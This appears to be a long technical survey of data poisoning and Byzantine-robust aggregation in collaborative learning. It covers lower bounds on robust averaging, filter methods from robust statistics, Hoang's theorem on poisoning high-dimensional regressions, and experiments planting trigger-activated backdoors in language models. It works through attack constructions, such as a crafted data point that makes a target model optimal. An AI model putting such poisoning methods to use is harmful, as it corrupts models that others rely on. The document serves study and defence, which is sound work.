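El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that some learning can be made safe from poisoners if a majority of users are honest and each honest user supplies enough data drawn independently from one common distribution. The honest gradients then lie close to the true gradient. A poisoner can send a vector near the others, which does little harm, or a distant one, which a robust rule largely ignores. For data from a common distribution, *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* gives a method that makes the remaining gradient as small as the developer likes, if the nodes can reach averaging agreement.

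The authors add that such learning is "intuitively" private, since one user's data looks like anybody else's. This is weaker than a differential privacy guarantee, which must hold for unusual users too.

They don't think large models meet these conditions. In a 2023 talk, *Secure statistics for collaborative algorithmic governance*, Hoang described heterogeneity and large models as "security killers". The amount of data is also an obstacle, since one person writes far too little to accurately estimate a gradient with billions of coordinates.

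When workers hold different data, an aggregation rule can miss the average even without an attacker. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives the example of an odd number of workers who hold +1 or −1 in almost equal numbers. The mean is close to 0, but Krum and both medians return +1 or −1.

They also trained a digit classifier with 20 honest workers, on data where some digits were much rarer than others. When all workers drew from the same mixture of digits, every rule reached at least 97.7% accuracy. When the workers held different digits, the plain average still reached 98.8%, but Krum fell to 89.9%, the geometric median to 82.6% and the coordinate-wise median to 80.4%. These rules treated the workers with rare digits as outliers. A form of clipped mean did as well as the plain average.

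In another test, 5 of 25 workers copied the messages of one honest worker. When each worker had different data, Krum's accuracy fell to 37%, compared with 93% for the plain average. No filter can recognize the copies as false, because an honest worker sent the same message.

### Whether the limit applies to large models

The step from averages to large models has a logical gap, because some method may secure language modelling even if no method can secure every learning problem. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cautiously write that training a large model is "unlikely to be easier" than mean estimation, citing the fact that training depends on averages throughout. But a developer only needs the final model to be good, and some errors in the averages computed during training may not matter.

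Karimireddy and colleagues found a case where they don't. They proved a minimum error for training with heterogeneous users and then showed that it can disappear if the model has enough parameters to fit every honest user at once. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) uses a measure of heterogeneity that helps to explain why:

average squared gap between users' gradients and their mean ≤ G² + B² × (length of the mean gradient)²

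If G is zero, honest users' gradients get closer together as training approaches the best model, which makes poisoned gradients harder to disguise. The measure also avoids a weakness of the constant K. In the rent example, a two-room flat at 6 has the gradient 8θ − 24 and a one-room flat at 2 has the gradient 2θ − 4. The gap between them, 6θ − 20, grows without limit as θ grows, so K is infinite and a guarantee of C × K is meaningless.

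This exception is awkward for El-Mhamdi and colleagues because their second premise is that the best models fit their training data exactly. They do not discuss the exception. But it alone would not make a language model safe. If two honest users complete the same context differently and nothing else in the text distinguishes them, no model can fit both exactly, so G stays above zero. The result also covers only the loss on honest users' data, so a model could fit every honest user perfectly and still repeat poisoners' claims on a subject that only poisoners have written about.

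Another difficulty is that the theorems measure distances between parameter vectors, while users care about what a model does. For example, suppose two networks each have two neurons, and each neuron has an input weight and an output weight. If the neurons have weights (1, 2) and (5, 3) in one network, and (5, 3) and (1, 2) in the other, the networks compute the same function, because the order of the neurons makes no difference. But their parameter vectors are √34, or about 5.8, apart, and averaging them gives two identical neurons and usually a different function. Conversely, a small change to the parameters can sometimes alter an important answer.

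Farhadkhani and colleagues acknowledge that a user's preferred model is "arguably ill-defined" for neural networks. They suggest in a footnote that the definition could refer to the network's function instead of its parameters, but do not work this out. Their theory applies to a network only if the developer freezes every layer except the last, which then behaves like a regression. The problem is smaller for gradients, since all users compute them at the same parameters, but a large error in a gradient may still have little effect on the model's answers.

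The equivalence between false data and false gradients also requires a convex loss, and the losses of neural networks are not convex. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) later tested what happens without convexity in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*. They computed a harmful gradient, then searched for images that would produce a similar one, and used these to attack a small image classifier with ten classes. When poisoned images made up 1% of each batch, three of four training runs collapsed. Sending the harmful gradients directly was more reliable and reduced accuracy to the level of guessing.

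The attack also failed to ruin the classifier when the researchers trained it with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each step and is common for large models. Even with 20% poison, the best accuracy fell only from 67% to about 62%, although training took several times as long to reach it. Unlike somebody who plants web pages, the attacker also knew the model's current parameters and could design new poison for every step. So the experiment shows that false data can sometimes do as much damage as false gradients in a neural network, but it doesn't show that the equivalence holds for language models.

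Finally, in the theory, every data point belongs to a user, but a developer who copies text from the web often doesn't know who wrote it. El-Mhamdi and colleagues reply that developers can usually trace data to a provider, and that security requires it. The first claim is plausible for a social network's own records but less so for scraped pages, where one person may write under many names.

A limit on training methods that rely on users' names also applies to methods that don't, because a developer who has the names could ignore them. Without names, the developer also can't stop a prolific poisoner from counting as many people. Someone who writes 100,000 posts has the same weight in the total loss as 100 users who write 1,000 each.

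The positive result for homogeneous data also becomes harder to use, because it relies on averaging each user's data to reduce chance variation. The developer could instead average random groups of examples, much as Karimireddy and colleagues do with workers' gradients before applying a robust rule. Averaging s examples divides the variance by s but can multiply the share of contaminated inputs by up to s. If one example in 1,000 is poisoned and each group has 1,000 examples, about 63% of the groups contain a poisoned example, so a guarantee that requires most groups to be clean no longer applies.

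## How far poisoners can shift a robust average

Even if most users are honest and a developer knows which user supplied each vector, the developer cannot compute the honest users' average exactly. In the second of their two theorems, El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove in a few lines that no method can reduce the error below a certain minimum. The harm this error does to a large model is harder to determine, because it depends on how the honest users differ from one another.

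### The lower bound and its proof

Suppose N users each supply a vector with d coordinates and a length of at most Δ. Of these users, f are poisoners, fewer than half, and the other N − f are honest. The developer wants the mean of the honest vectors but doesn't know which ones they are. The theorem states that no method can keep the squared error at or below

f²Δ² / (2(N − f)²)

for every set of vectors and every choice of honest users. The proof constructs one set of vectors that fits two different stories.

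1. Pick any direction and let u be the vector of length 1 that points that way. Put N − f users at −Δu and the other f at Δu, on the opposite side of the ball.
2. In the first story, everyone at −Δu is honest and everyone at Δu is a poisoner. The honest mean is −Δu.
3. In the second story, the f users at Δu are honest, and f of the users at −Δu are poisoners who copy their neighbours. The honest users are then N − 2f people at −Δu and f people at Δu, and their mean is −Δu + (2f/(N − f))Δu.
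4. The two means are 2fΔ/(N − f) apart. The developer receives the same vectors in both stories, so any method gives the same answer in both. No answer can be closer than half that distance to both means, so in one story the error is at least fΔ/(N − f).

The square of this error is twice the figure in the theorem. The authors note that any factor below 1 could replace the ½.

With ten users, one poisoner and Δ = 9, nine users are at −9 and one is at +9. The honest mean is −9 in the first story and −7 in the second. The safest answer is −8, which is wrong by 1 in both stories. The plain average is −7.2, which is wrong by 1.8 in the first story and by 0.2 in the second.

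The plain average does fairly well because, under the theorem, the poisoners' vectors must also lie inside the ball. Together, the poisoners can shift the average by at most 2fΔ/N, which is less than twice the minimum. A developer who knows Δ could shorten every vector longer than Δ to length Δ, take the plain average and come within a factor of two of the best possible guarantee. A more elaborate method can do much better only if the developer knows something else about the honest users.

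### The example with a trillion parameters

El-Mhamdi and colleagues apply the theorem to a model with d = 10¹² parameters and one malicious user in every thousand. They take Δ to be about √d, which is 10⁶. The minimum error is then 10⁶/999, or about 1,000, and its square is about 10⁶. They consider one in a thousand "extremely optimistic", given that Facebook removed 6 billion fake accounts in 2019. If one user in ten were malicious, the minimum error would be about 111,000.

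The formula for the error does not contain d, the number of parameters, so one poisoner in a thousand can cause an error of about a thousandth of Δ whether the model has two parameters or a trillion. The number of parameters matters only through the assumption that Δ grows as √d. This holds if each coordinate is typically about 1 in size, because a vector of d such coordinates has length of about √d. With a trillion parameters, the same share of poisoners could then cause an error of about 1,000. If each coordinate were about 0.001, the error would be about 1, but it would be just as large relative to the users' vectors.

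An error of 1,000 can look harmless or disastrous. Spread evenly over 10¹² coordinates, it changes each of them by 0.001, where honest users typically vary by 1. With a million users, chance alone would make the average of each coordinate wrong by about that much. On this reading, poisoners do no more damage than an ordinary sampling error. (Sampling errors partly cancel over many training steps, however, while Karimireddy and colleagues describe attacks that add a small bias at every step until training fails.)

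If the whole error lies in one direction, the average moves by 1,000 in that direction, where honest users typically vary by 1, so it ends up far from anything an honest user would submit. If that direction determines what the model says about vaccines, the poisoners can choose its answer. On this reading, nobody should train a large model on public data.

The same error can be small in every coordinate and large in one direction. Adding 0.001 to every coordinate moves the average by 1,000 along the diagonal, the direction in which all coordinates rise together. If honest users' coordinates each vary by 1, independently of one another, they also vary by only 1 along the diagonal. A developer who checks one coordinate at a time would see nothing unusual.

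The theorem does not prove the disastrous reading, though. In the second scenario of its proof, one honest user in 999 is two million away from the others, along the same line as the error. This makes the standard deviation of honest users along that line about 63,000, so an error of 1,000 is small by comparison. The proof does not show what poisoners can do when honest users vary by only about 1 in every direction.

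### Filters that look for stretched directions

Robust statistics, the study of estimation from partly corrupted data, has an answer for that case. Diakonikolas and Kane explain it in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019), where an adversary inspects all the data and then replaces a share q of it with anything.

Simple methods do badly against this adversary. In high dimensions, a typical honest vector is about √d away from the mean. Poisoners can place all their vectors at that distance in one direction without any of them looking like an outlier, which moves the plain average by q√d. With q = 0.001 and d = 10¹², that is 1,000, so the disastrous reading is correct for the plain average. The geometric median and the coordinate-wise median can also have an error proportional to q√d. The statistician John Tukey proposed a better generalization of the median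 decades ago, but it takes far too long to compute in high dimensions.

The newer methods detect the poisoners as a group. To move the average by s in some direction, poisoners who supply a share q of the vectors must place them about s/q from the mean in that direction. This adds at least q × (s/q)² = s²/q to the variance along it. If q is 0.001, a shift of 1,000 adds 10⁹, while the variance among honest users is 1. A *filter* uses this added variance to detect the poisoners.

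1. Find the direction in which the vectors vary most.
2. If the variance there is not much larger than honest users would produce, return the average.
3. Otherwise, remove the vectors that lie farthest out in that direction, or give them less weight, and start again.

A filter also removes some honest users, but its design ensures that it removes more poisoners. The poisoners it misses do little harm, because a large shift in the average would have shown up in the variance.

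A shift of √q, about 0.03 in the example, adds only 1 to the variance. This is no more than honest users might produce, so the guarantee stops at about this size. Suppose that honest vectors are independent draws from one distribution with a variance of at most σ² in every direction, and that N is at least of order d/q, ignoring logarithmic factors. Then an algorithm with a practical running time (polynomial in the size of the data) finds the mean with high probability to within

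C × σ × √q

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on d. Apart from the constant, no method can do better.

This agrees with the EPFL theorem. In the second scenario of the proof, the standard deviation of honest users is about 2Δ√q when q is small. If this standard deviation is capped at σ, Δ can be at most σ/(2√q). At that limit, the minimum error qΔ is σ√q/2. So when honest users' variance is limited in every direction, the proof that seemed to rule out robust averages in high dimensions gives the optimistic formula, up to a constant.

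In *Resilience*, Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant (2017) identify a more general condition for recovering a mean. A dataset is resilient if removing any small part of it hardly changes the mean. The honest users' data in the second story is not resilient, because removing the f people at Δu moves the mean to −Δu.

Filters also work in experiments. In the simulations for *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017), the error of earlier methods rose with the number of dimensions, while the filter's error stayed almost constant and was hard to tell apart from ordinary sampling error.

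### How many users a filter needs

The guarantee requires about d/q users, which in the example is 10¹⁵, more than 100,000 times the world's population. A filter can still be useful with fewer. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia (2020), in *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability*, give a bound that separates the two sources of error. With σ = 1 and a fixed chance of failure, it is of order

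√q + √(d/N)

The first term is the error the poisoners add, and the second is the sampling error that would exist without them. With a billion users, the first is about 0.03 and the second about 32. The condition N ≥ d/q only makes the sampling error as small as the poisoning error.

The method behind this bound puts users into random groups, averages each group and runs a filter on the averages. Most groups contain no poisoner because there are many more groups than poisoners. For example, a million users with 1,000 poisoners could form 100,000 groups of ten, and at most 1% of the groups would contain a poisoner.

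The EPFL theorem uses a slightly different target, the mean of the honest users who took part. Sampling error therefore doesn't count, but having few users still helps the poisoners. A billion vectors can vary in at most a billion directions. If their total variance is 10¹², the average variance in those directions is 1,000, even though the underlying distribution has a variance of 1 in each direction. This extra variation makes poisoned vectors harder to distinguish from honest ones, so poisoners can shift the average by about √(0.001 × 1,000) = 1. This is 30 times the ideal figure but a thousandth of the shift they could cause in the plain average.

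The problem may also be smaller than the number of parameters suggests. *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* (Oliveira, Rico and Thompson, 2026) gives bounds that use the *effective rank* instead of d. The effective rank is the total variance divided by the largest variance in any one direction. If users vary equally in only 1,000 directions, it is 1,000, however many parameters the model has. In the example, a million users would then be enough to reduce the sampling error to 0.03.

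At each step, their methods compute the direction in which the data is most stretched, and they may discard up to just under a third of the data's weight in total. They adapt automatically when honest data has few extreme values. If the fourth moments are bounded (a stricter limit on extreme values than bounded variance), the poisoning error can fall from order √q to order q^¾, or from about 0.03 to 0.006. Their methods achieve this if the developer knows how much honest users vary in each direction, or if honest users vary equally in all directions. Otherwise, the guarantee remains at order √q. Earlier results suggest that a large class of fast algorithms cannot improve on this without roughly d² samples, or 10²⁴ in the example.

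A filter for a model of this size would also require a lot of computation. It has to compare whole gradients at every training step, and a million gradients, each with 10¹² coordinates, contain 10¹⁸ numbers in total.

### The choice of measure

The optimistic and pessimistic results use different measures of how much honest users differ. The table compares three of these measures in a case where one user in a thousand is a poisoner and the honest users' 10¹² coordinates vary independently, each with a variance of 1. The last column gives the error, ignoring constants, that no method can rule out if the developer knows only that measure.

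| Measure of honest users' differences | Value | Minimum guaranteed error |
|---|---|---|
| Largest length of a vector | about 10⁶ | about 1,000 |
| Total variance, meaning the average squared distance from the mean | 10¹² | about 32,000 |
| Variance in the direction where users vary most | 1 | about 0.03, plus sampling error |

The second row uses a result from Bareilles, El-Mhamdi and colleagues. They prove that for every aggregation rule, some input leads to a squared error of at least f/(N − 2f) times the honest users' total variance. With N = 1,000 users and f = 1 poisoner, this factor is about 0.001. For Krum, which returns a single user's vector, the worst-case factor is at least 0.998. For the version of MultiKrum that averages 999 of the 1,000 vectors, it is between 0.004 and 1.1.

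The same honest users fit all three rows, but the first two rows also fit very different groups of people. Suppose one honest user in a thousand writes in a rare language, and these users' vectors all lie a million away from everyone else's in one direction. The variance in that direction is 0.001 × 10¹² = 10⁹, so σ is about 32,000 and σ√q is 1,000. The bound from robust statistics is then as large as the EPFL figure. A filter that removes these users stops the model from learning their language, but keeping them also lets in an equal number of poisoners who imitate them.

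The size of the limit depends on whether honest users' differences are scattered over many directions or concentrated in a few. Real users form groups by language, profession and politics, so a variance of 1 in every direction is too optimistic. But the EPFL example assumes the worst arrangement that fits inside the ball. Neither theorem determines where actual users lie between these extremes, so a developer would have to measure it from the gradients of a particular model.

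EPFL researchers have used the directional measure themselves. *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (2023) presents a training method whose remaining error is proportional to the honest gradients' variance in the direction where they vary most. Their total variance can be up to d times larger, where d is the number of model parameters.

### Breakdown points and training with different users

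Youssef Allouah, Rachid Guerraoui and three EPFL colleagues write in *Robust Distributed Learning* that established lower bounds on the learning error for training as a whole are "essentially vacuous" when users differ. Those bounds assume a fixed limit on the differences between honest gradients, which even the rent example violates. This criticism doesn't affect the theorem about averages. Guerraoui and two of the others also co-wrote the paper on large AI models.

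Their own limits use G, the disagreement that remains when the average gradient is zero, and B, the rate at which disagreement grows with that gradient. For bowl-shaped losses with a curvature of at least μ, they prove that a method can guarantee a finite error only if

f/N < 1/(2 + B²)

and that the guaranteed gap to the lowest possible loss must then be at least

(1/(8μ)) × f/(N − (2 + B²)f) × G²

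The first expression gives the *breakdown point*, the share of poisoners at which every guarantee fails. It is one half if B is zero, a quarter if B² is 2, and a tenth if B² is 8. One poisoner per thousand users is below the breakdown point unless B² reaches 998.

The proof again uses two explanations of the same data, but it also varies how strongly users care about the result. Suppose that two of ten users want the model to be at a point z, two want it to be at 0, and the other six also prefer 0. One of the two pairs consists of poisoners. If all users care equally, the best model is at 0 when the first pair is fake and at 0.25z when the second pair is. If the six care only a thirtieth as much as the others, the best model when the second pair is fake moves to 0.91z. The indifferent majority then offers little protection, and the result depends on which pair the developer believes.

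An experiment on handwritten digits fits this theory. Ten honest workers each held images of a single digit, and the attackers reversed the signs of their gradients. Training failed with all four aggregation rules once attackers made up more than a quarter of the workers, well below the classical threshold of one half.

Each of those rules was applied after a step called nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces every vector with the average of its N − f nearest vectors, itself included. Suppose the numbers are 2, 3, 4, 11 and 100, and the 100 comes from an attacker. Mixing turns each of the first four into 5 and the last into 29.5. The median is then 5, which equals the honest mean, whereas it was 4 before mixing. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) describes training with this step as an optimal solution when participants' data differ. Allouah and colleagues show that it comes within a constant factor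 of their minimum error, but the method may break down at a smaller share of poisoners than the theory allows.

Later work has extended these limits without removing them. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) derives a tight minimum error using two honest workers and a model with one parameter, so disagreement alone can produce this error. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026) allows losses whose curvature changes during training, but the method it analyses still stops improving at a level set by the aggregation rule and the differences between workers' gradients.

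G is zero, however, if one model can fit every honest user. Suppose a two-room flat costs 6 and a one-room flat costs 3. Their gradients are 8θ − 24 and 2θ − 6, and both are zero at θ = 3. The average gradient is 5(θ − 3), and each gradient differs from it by 3(θ − 3), so G = 0 and B² = 9/25 = 0.36.

The minimum error can then disappear, but the proof by Karimireddy and colleagues requires B² to be less than 1/(60cq), where c is a constant that depends on the aggregation rule. With one poisoner per thousand and c = 1, B² must be below about 17. Allouah and colleagues need only κB² < 1, where κ is the rule's robustness coefficient. The best conceivable rule would allow B² up to 998.

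Even then, poisoners may be able to slow training. In the guarantee of Allouah and colleagues, the speed of training contains the factor 1 − κB². If κB² is 0.9, reaching a given accuracy can take about ten times as many steps as without poisoners. The researchers also observed a slowdown in their experiments, but left open whether a better method could avoid it.

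## Whether more parameters give poisoners more power

A poisoned model with a trillion parameters might still give better answers than one with a million, so a large error in an averaged gradient does not by itself make a large model a bad choice. In *The poison of dimensionality* (2024), Lê-Nguyên Hoang studied whether extra parameters can leave a developer worse off once some of the data is poisoned. The worst case is *arbitrary model manipulation*, in which poisoners can find false data that makes training produce any list of parameters they want.

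### One data point against an undefended model

Hoang's theorem covers linear and logistic regression. Both multiply each *feature* of an input, such as the number of rooms in a flat, by a parameter and add up the results. Logistic regression then turns the sum into a probability. In both, a data point's gradient is its prediction error multiplied by its list of features. A poisoner who may choose any features and any label can therefore produce any gradient.

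Without a defence, one such data point is enough. The three flats in the earlier example had two rooms for 6, one room for 2 and three rooms for 6. The best model for them predicts about 2.3 per room, but a poisoner wants it to predict 10. At θ = 10 the three gradients are 56, 16 and 144, which total 216. The poisoner lists a six-room flat at 78. Its gradient at θ = 10 is 2 × (60 − 78) × 6 = −216, so the four gradients sum to zero and 10 becomes the best model for the four flats. This works with any number of parameters and honest data points, although the false values may have to be extreme. A developer can block it by limiting the values a data point may contain, or by using a robust aggregation rule.

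### The theorem

Hoang considers a developer who applies such a rule to the gradients of single data points. The rule is either the geometric median or a clipped mean with a starting guess of zero. If most data points are honest, poisoners cannot push the output of either rule arbitrarily far. Hoang proves that they may still be able to dictate the model, under these conditions:

- The model is a linear or logistic regression with d parameters, and d is at least 1,024.
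- The H honest feature vectors are independent draws from one *isotropic* distribution, which favours no direction over any other.
- The poisoners choose both the features and the labels of their P data points.
- d is at least 169H²/P².
- H is at least 6,272 × d × ln d, where ln is the natural logarithm.

For any target model, with probability at least 1 − 2/d, some set of P poisoned points then makes the target a *stationary point*. The robust gradient is zero there, so training that reaches the target stays there. Cleaner honest labels do not prevent this, because the proof uses only the directions of the honest features.

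### Why honest data counts for so little

Suppose training has reached the poisoners' target. The geometric median treats each gradient as a pull of strength 1, regardless of its length. A poisoned point whose gradient is zero can resist a pull of up to 1 in any direction, so P such points can hold the median at zero as long as the combined pull of the honest gradients is at most P.

With one parameter, H honest data points could all pull the same way, with a total strength of H. With a large number of parameters, d, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed direction, and the typical overlap is about 1/√d. If d is 10,000, only about 1% of each honest pull points towards the right model and the rest mostly cancels out, so the honest total is of order H/√d. Poisoners can all pull in one direction, so each can count about √d times as much as an honest data point.

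Hoang bounds the average honest pull by 12/√d. The condition on H keeps chance variation below another 1/√d per point, so the honest total is at most 13H/√d. This is no more than P when d ≥ 169H²/P².

The attack on the geometric median is easy for linear regression. Poisoners draw ordinary-looking inputs and label them as their target model would, so their features are statistically indistinguishable from honest ones. The plain average is less vulnerable to this attack. If 1% of the data follows the target model and the features are otherwise alike, ordinary regression moves only 1% of the way towards that model. The geometric median protects against enormous gradients by ignoring their length, which discards information that would have helped here.

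Poisoners who can change only the labels of honest data lose the advantage of choosing a direction. Hoang estimates that such attacks are √d times less harmful, and argues that researchers should not use them as the standard test of a defence.

### How large a model and how much data

If there are 100 honest data points for every poisoned one, the theorem applies to models with at least 169 × 100², or about 1.7 million, parameters. At that size, it also requires about 1.5 × 10¹¹ honest data points, or 90,000 per parameter. Apertus, the Swiss language model, was trained on only about 210 tokens per parameter.

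Hoang remarks that his proof also works with less honest data, provided that P is at least 728√(H ln d). The inequalities in the proof give a factor of about 1,030 instead of 728. Under this condition, poisoners only need to double their number when the honest data quadruples. But this condition doesn't help in the example, because a poisoned share of 1% satisfies it only if H is again at least 1.5 × 10¹¹.

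These huge numbers come from generous rounding in the proof. For H independent pulls of strength 1, the expected squared length of their sum is H + H(H − 1)m², where m is the length of the average pull. In an isotropic distribution, m is at most about 0.8/√d. The sum is therefore typically no longer than about

√(H + 0.64H²/d)

With a million honest points and 100,000 parameters, about 2,700 poisoned points, less than 0.3% of the data, can make a chosen model stationary under the geometric median. If 1% of the data is poisoned and honest data is plentiful, this attack becomes possible at about 6,400 parameters. So a model with slightly fewer than 1.7 million parameters can be vulnerable even though the theorem doesn't cover it.

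### Whether training would reach the target

Hoang does not prove that training that starts elsewhere would end at the poisoners' target, and with the geometric median it might not. If the honest labels contain no noise, all honest gradients are zero at the honest model. When more than half of the vectors are identical, the geometric median equals them, so the honest model is also a stationary point. Training then has at least two points where it can stop, and the theorem does not determine which one it reaches.

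The danger is clearer for the clipped mean. Clipping a data point's gradient has the same effect as capping how steep its loss can get. In both kinds of regression, the capped losses still add up to a bowl shape, so every stationary point is a lowest point, and training with small enough steps ends at one. If poisoners make their target model the only lowest point, training will end there, wherever it starts.

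### Experiments with smaller and larger models

Hoang's experiments test whether making the model smaller can defend against poisoning. A developer who uses only d of the available features gives up information but also leaves poisoners fewer numbers to manipulate. Hoang calls this reducing the *attack surface*.

In the first experiments he generated 5,000 honest data points, with up to 5,000 features for linear regression and 1,000 for logistic regression. The true weight of the k-th feature was 1/√k, so the early features were the most useful. He trained models on the first d features, using either the coordinate-wise median or the trimmed mean as a defence, and averaged the results over 10 random datasets.

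Adding features at first reduced the error, but beyond some point it increased the error, until the model did worse than one with all its parameters at zero. Only 2 poisoned points among 5,002 data points did serious damage to linear regression with the trimmed mean. The coordinate-wise median tolerated more poison, but less than 1% still did serious damage. The best number of features fell as the number of poisoned points rose.

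Hoang found similar U-shaped error curves on the MNIST digits and on FashionMNIST, a matching collection of clothing images. Hoang turned each image's 784 pixels into d random features and trained a linear classifier with 10d parameters on them. The defence was the trimmed mean, and poison made up at most 1% of the data. With 60 poisons for 60,000 images, each batch of 1,000 contained one poison.

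These results support the idea that more parameters can help poisoners, but they probably overstate what someone could do by submitting false data. Hoang's attackers sent false gradients, which they could recalculate at every step. In the first experiments, these gradients pointed away from the true model and were a thousand times as long as the distance to it. A single data point can reproduce any gradient at one moment of training, but a fixed dataset cannot keep adapting, and Boudou and colleagues show that the ability to adapt can matter. In the image experiments, sending gradients also let the attackers control 10d numbers, whereas someone who submits a picture controls only 784 pixels.

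The largest linear models had as many parameters as honest data points. At that ratio, the honest data barely determines some combinations of parameters, so a small influence from poisoners can change the model a lot. The theorem instead concerns models with far more data points than parameters.

### Defences that the theorem does not cover

Hoang leaves open whether other defences fail in the same way, but he suggests that high dimension might defeat any reasonable aggregation rule. For linear regression as a whole, earlier work already rules out such a general impossibility. *Efficient Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Robust Linear Regression* (2018) presents an algorithm for features with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. An adversary may corrupt a share q of the data points, including their features. The algorithm's error is of order

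σ × q × log(1/q)

where σ is the typical size of the noise in honest labels. The number of parameters does not appear. No method can reduce the error below order qσ, even with unlimited data.

*On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (Adil, Błasiok and colleagues, 2026) reports that the algorithm needs roughly d/q² data points if the developer knows that the features are isotropic. With 1.7 million parameters (d) and 1% poison (q), that is about 1.7 × 10¹⁰ data points, ignoring constants and logarithms. Hoang's theorem assumes nine times as many. So with the same honest data, poisoners can make any model stationary under the geometric median, while this algorithm limits the error to about 5% of the label noise, ignoring constants.

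Size becomes a problem again when the developer doesn't know how the features vary. Let κ be the features' variance in their most variable direction divided by their variance in the least variable one. Adil and colleagues give a fast algorithm with an error of order σ√(qκ), but it works only if qκ is small. They also prove that a broad class of efficient algorithms cannot do substantially better without roughly d² data points, which is about 3 × 10¹² in the example. If qκ is large, their results suggest that efficient methods may need far more than d data points even to clearly beat a model that always predicts zero. More parameters then increase the data that a fast, secure method needs, although a slow enough method could work with much less.

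Filters are also becoming fast enough to be practical for neural networks. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter, RandEigen, that takes time roughly proportional to the number of vectors times d. It was more than 300 times faster than the older filter once d exceeded 8,000.

In tests, RandEigen mitigated all ten attacks, including attacks on language models, and it reduced accuracy by at most 2% when there was no attack. Its guarantee holds only if less than a twelfth of the vectors are corrupt and the honest data is resilient to the removal of a small part. Lee and colleagues warn that an attack might still succeed through many small shifts that a filter allows.

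### From regression to neural networks

Hoang offers only informal arguments about neural networks. For a given input, a classifier's gradient can take only as many values as there are possible answers. He conjectures that the number of parameters at which poisoners could control a network rises in proportion to the number of answers, so a network that chooses among 100,000 words would need 100,000 times as many parameters. He expects the real threshold to be even higher, because a network's gradients from honest data are not spread evenly over all directions.

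There may also be no input that produces the gradient a poisoner wants. Each new parameter in a regression comes with a new feature that the poisoner can set, but a developer can enlarge a neural network without adding inputs. Bouaziz and colleagues point out that a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has only 3,072 adjustable values, far fewer than the parameters of a typical network, so poisoned images cannot produce every false gradient.

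Grouping data by source could make honest gradients more informative. Hoang conjectures that if each source supplies n data points and the developer averages them before applying the robust rule, the threshold rises by a factor of n, with H and P now counting sources. With 1,000 data points per source, the threshold would rise from 1.7 million parameters to 1.7 billion, if the constant stayed the same. This assumes that all honest sources want the same model, and differences between them would help the poisoners. A regularization term can also prevent poisoners from reaching very large parameter values, but it gives little protection against targets with small values.

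### Smaller models as a defence

Hoang concludes that, in many highly adversarial settings, models should not exceed billions of parameters. His formula puts the threshold at a billion parameters when about one data point in 2,400 is poisoned. But the formula comes from regression with two particular defences, so it cannot set a size limit for language models. To choose the best size, a developer would also have to guess how much of the data is poisoned.

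Fine-tuning experiments show that training fewer parameters can make a model more resistant to one kind of poisoning but more vulnerable to another. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA adapters. LoRA was more resistant to backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a chosen trigger, but more vulnerable to poison intended to reduce accuracy in general.

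The ratio of parameters to data may matter more than the number of parameters. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, analysed a regression in which rare, extreme examples carry useful information. The developer limits the influence of extreme values, which reduces the effect of the poison but also discards some of that information. If the chance of an example larger than t falls as 1/t⁴, the harm from a poisoned share q grows as q^0.67 when the number of parameters grows in proportion to the data, and as q^1.5 when data is plentiful for each parameter. With one poisoned example in a thousand, q^0.67 is about 0.01 and q^1.5 is about 0.00003, so more data per parameter could make a small amount of poison much less harmful.

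Model size has no single effect on poisoning in language models either. Among the small models that Halder and colleagues trained, larger ones lost more performance from the same amount of poison, and their losses rose faster as poison was added. However, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

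Some guarantees do not depend on model size. *Tuning without Peeking* (2025) describes a way to adjust a trained language model using people's preferences, with a proved limit on the probability that poisoners change the final result. To have a significant effect, poisoners must control a number of preferences per round that grows with the square root of the number of users. The limit holds even if they have unlimited computing power and know everything about the system. It covers only this adjustment, so the model may still contain poison from its original training data.

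## Poisoning experiments on language models

The theorems leave open how much poison it takes to change a real language model, and what the change looks like. Researchers have tested this by training models on data that they had poisoned themselves. Their experiments concern different kinds of harm:

- A *backdoor* affects the model only when its trigger appears.
- A *general shift* changes the model's answers to ordinary questions, for example by making it favour one company or government.
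- *Full control*, the subject of Hoang's theorem on linear models, means that the poisoner can choose every parameter.

The error described by the EPFL theorem about averages could be a backdoor or a general shift in a model's behavior. The EPFL researchers' example, a model that repeats propaganda, is a general shift. The main experiments on language models have produced backdoors and shifts, but not full control of a model.

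### A nearly constant number of documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a simple backdoor in a language model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained larger models on more text, usually about 20 tokens per parameter. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each dataset to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

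The 250 documents mentioned earlier were enough to poison models of every size tested, but 100 were not. The researchers measured the effect using perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is. An increase of 50 after the trigger means the text is noticeably garbled, and successful attacks caused increases of more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

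If each token counts as a user, the EPFL bound here is only about 1.6 millionths of Δ. But that is the minimum error with the best possible defence, and these models had none. The clean text probably also did little to counteract the poison, because it hardly ever contained the trigger phrase. If so, more clean text would not correct what the model had learned about that phrase.

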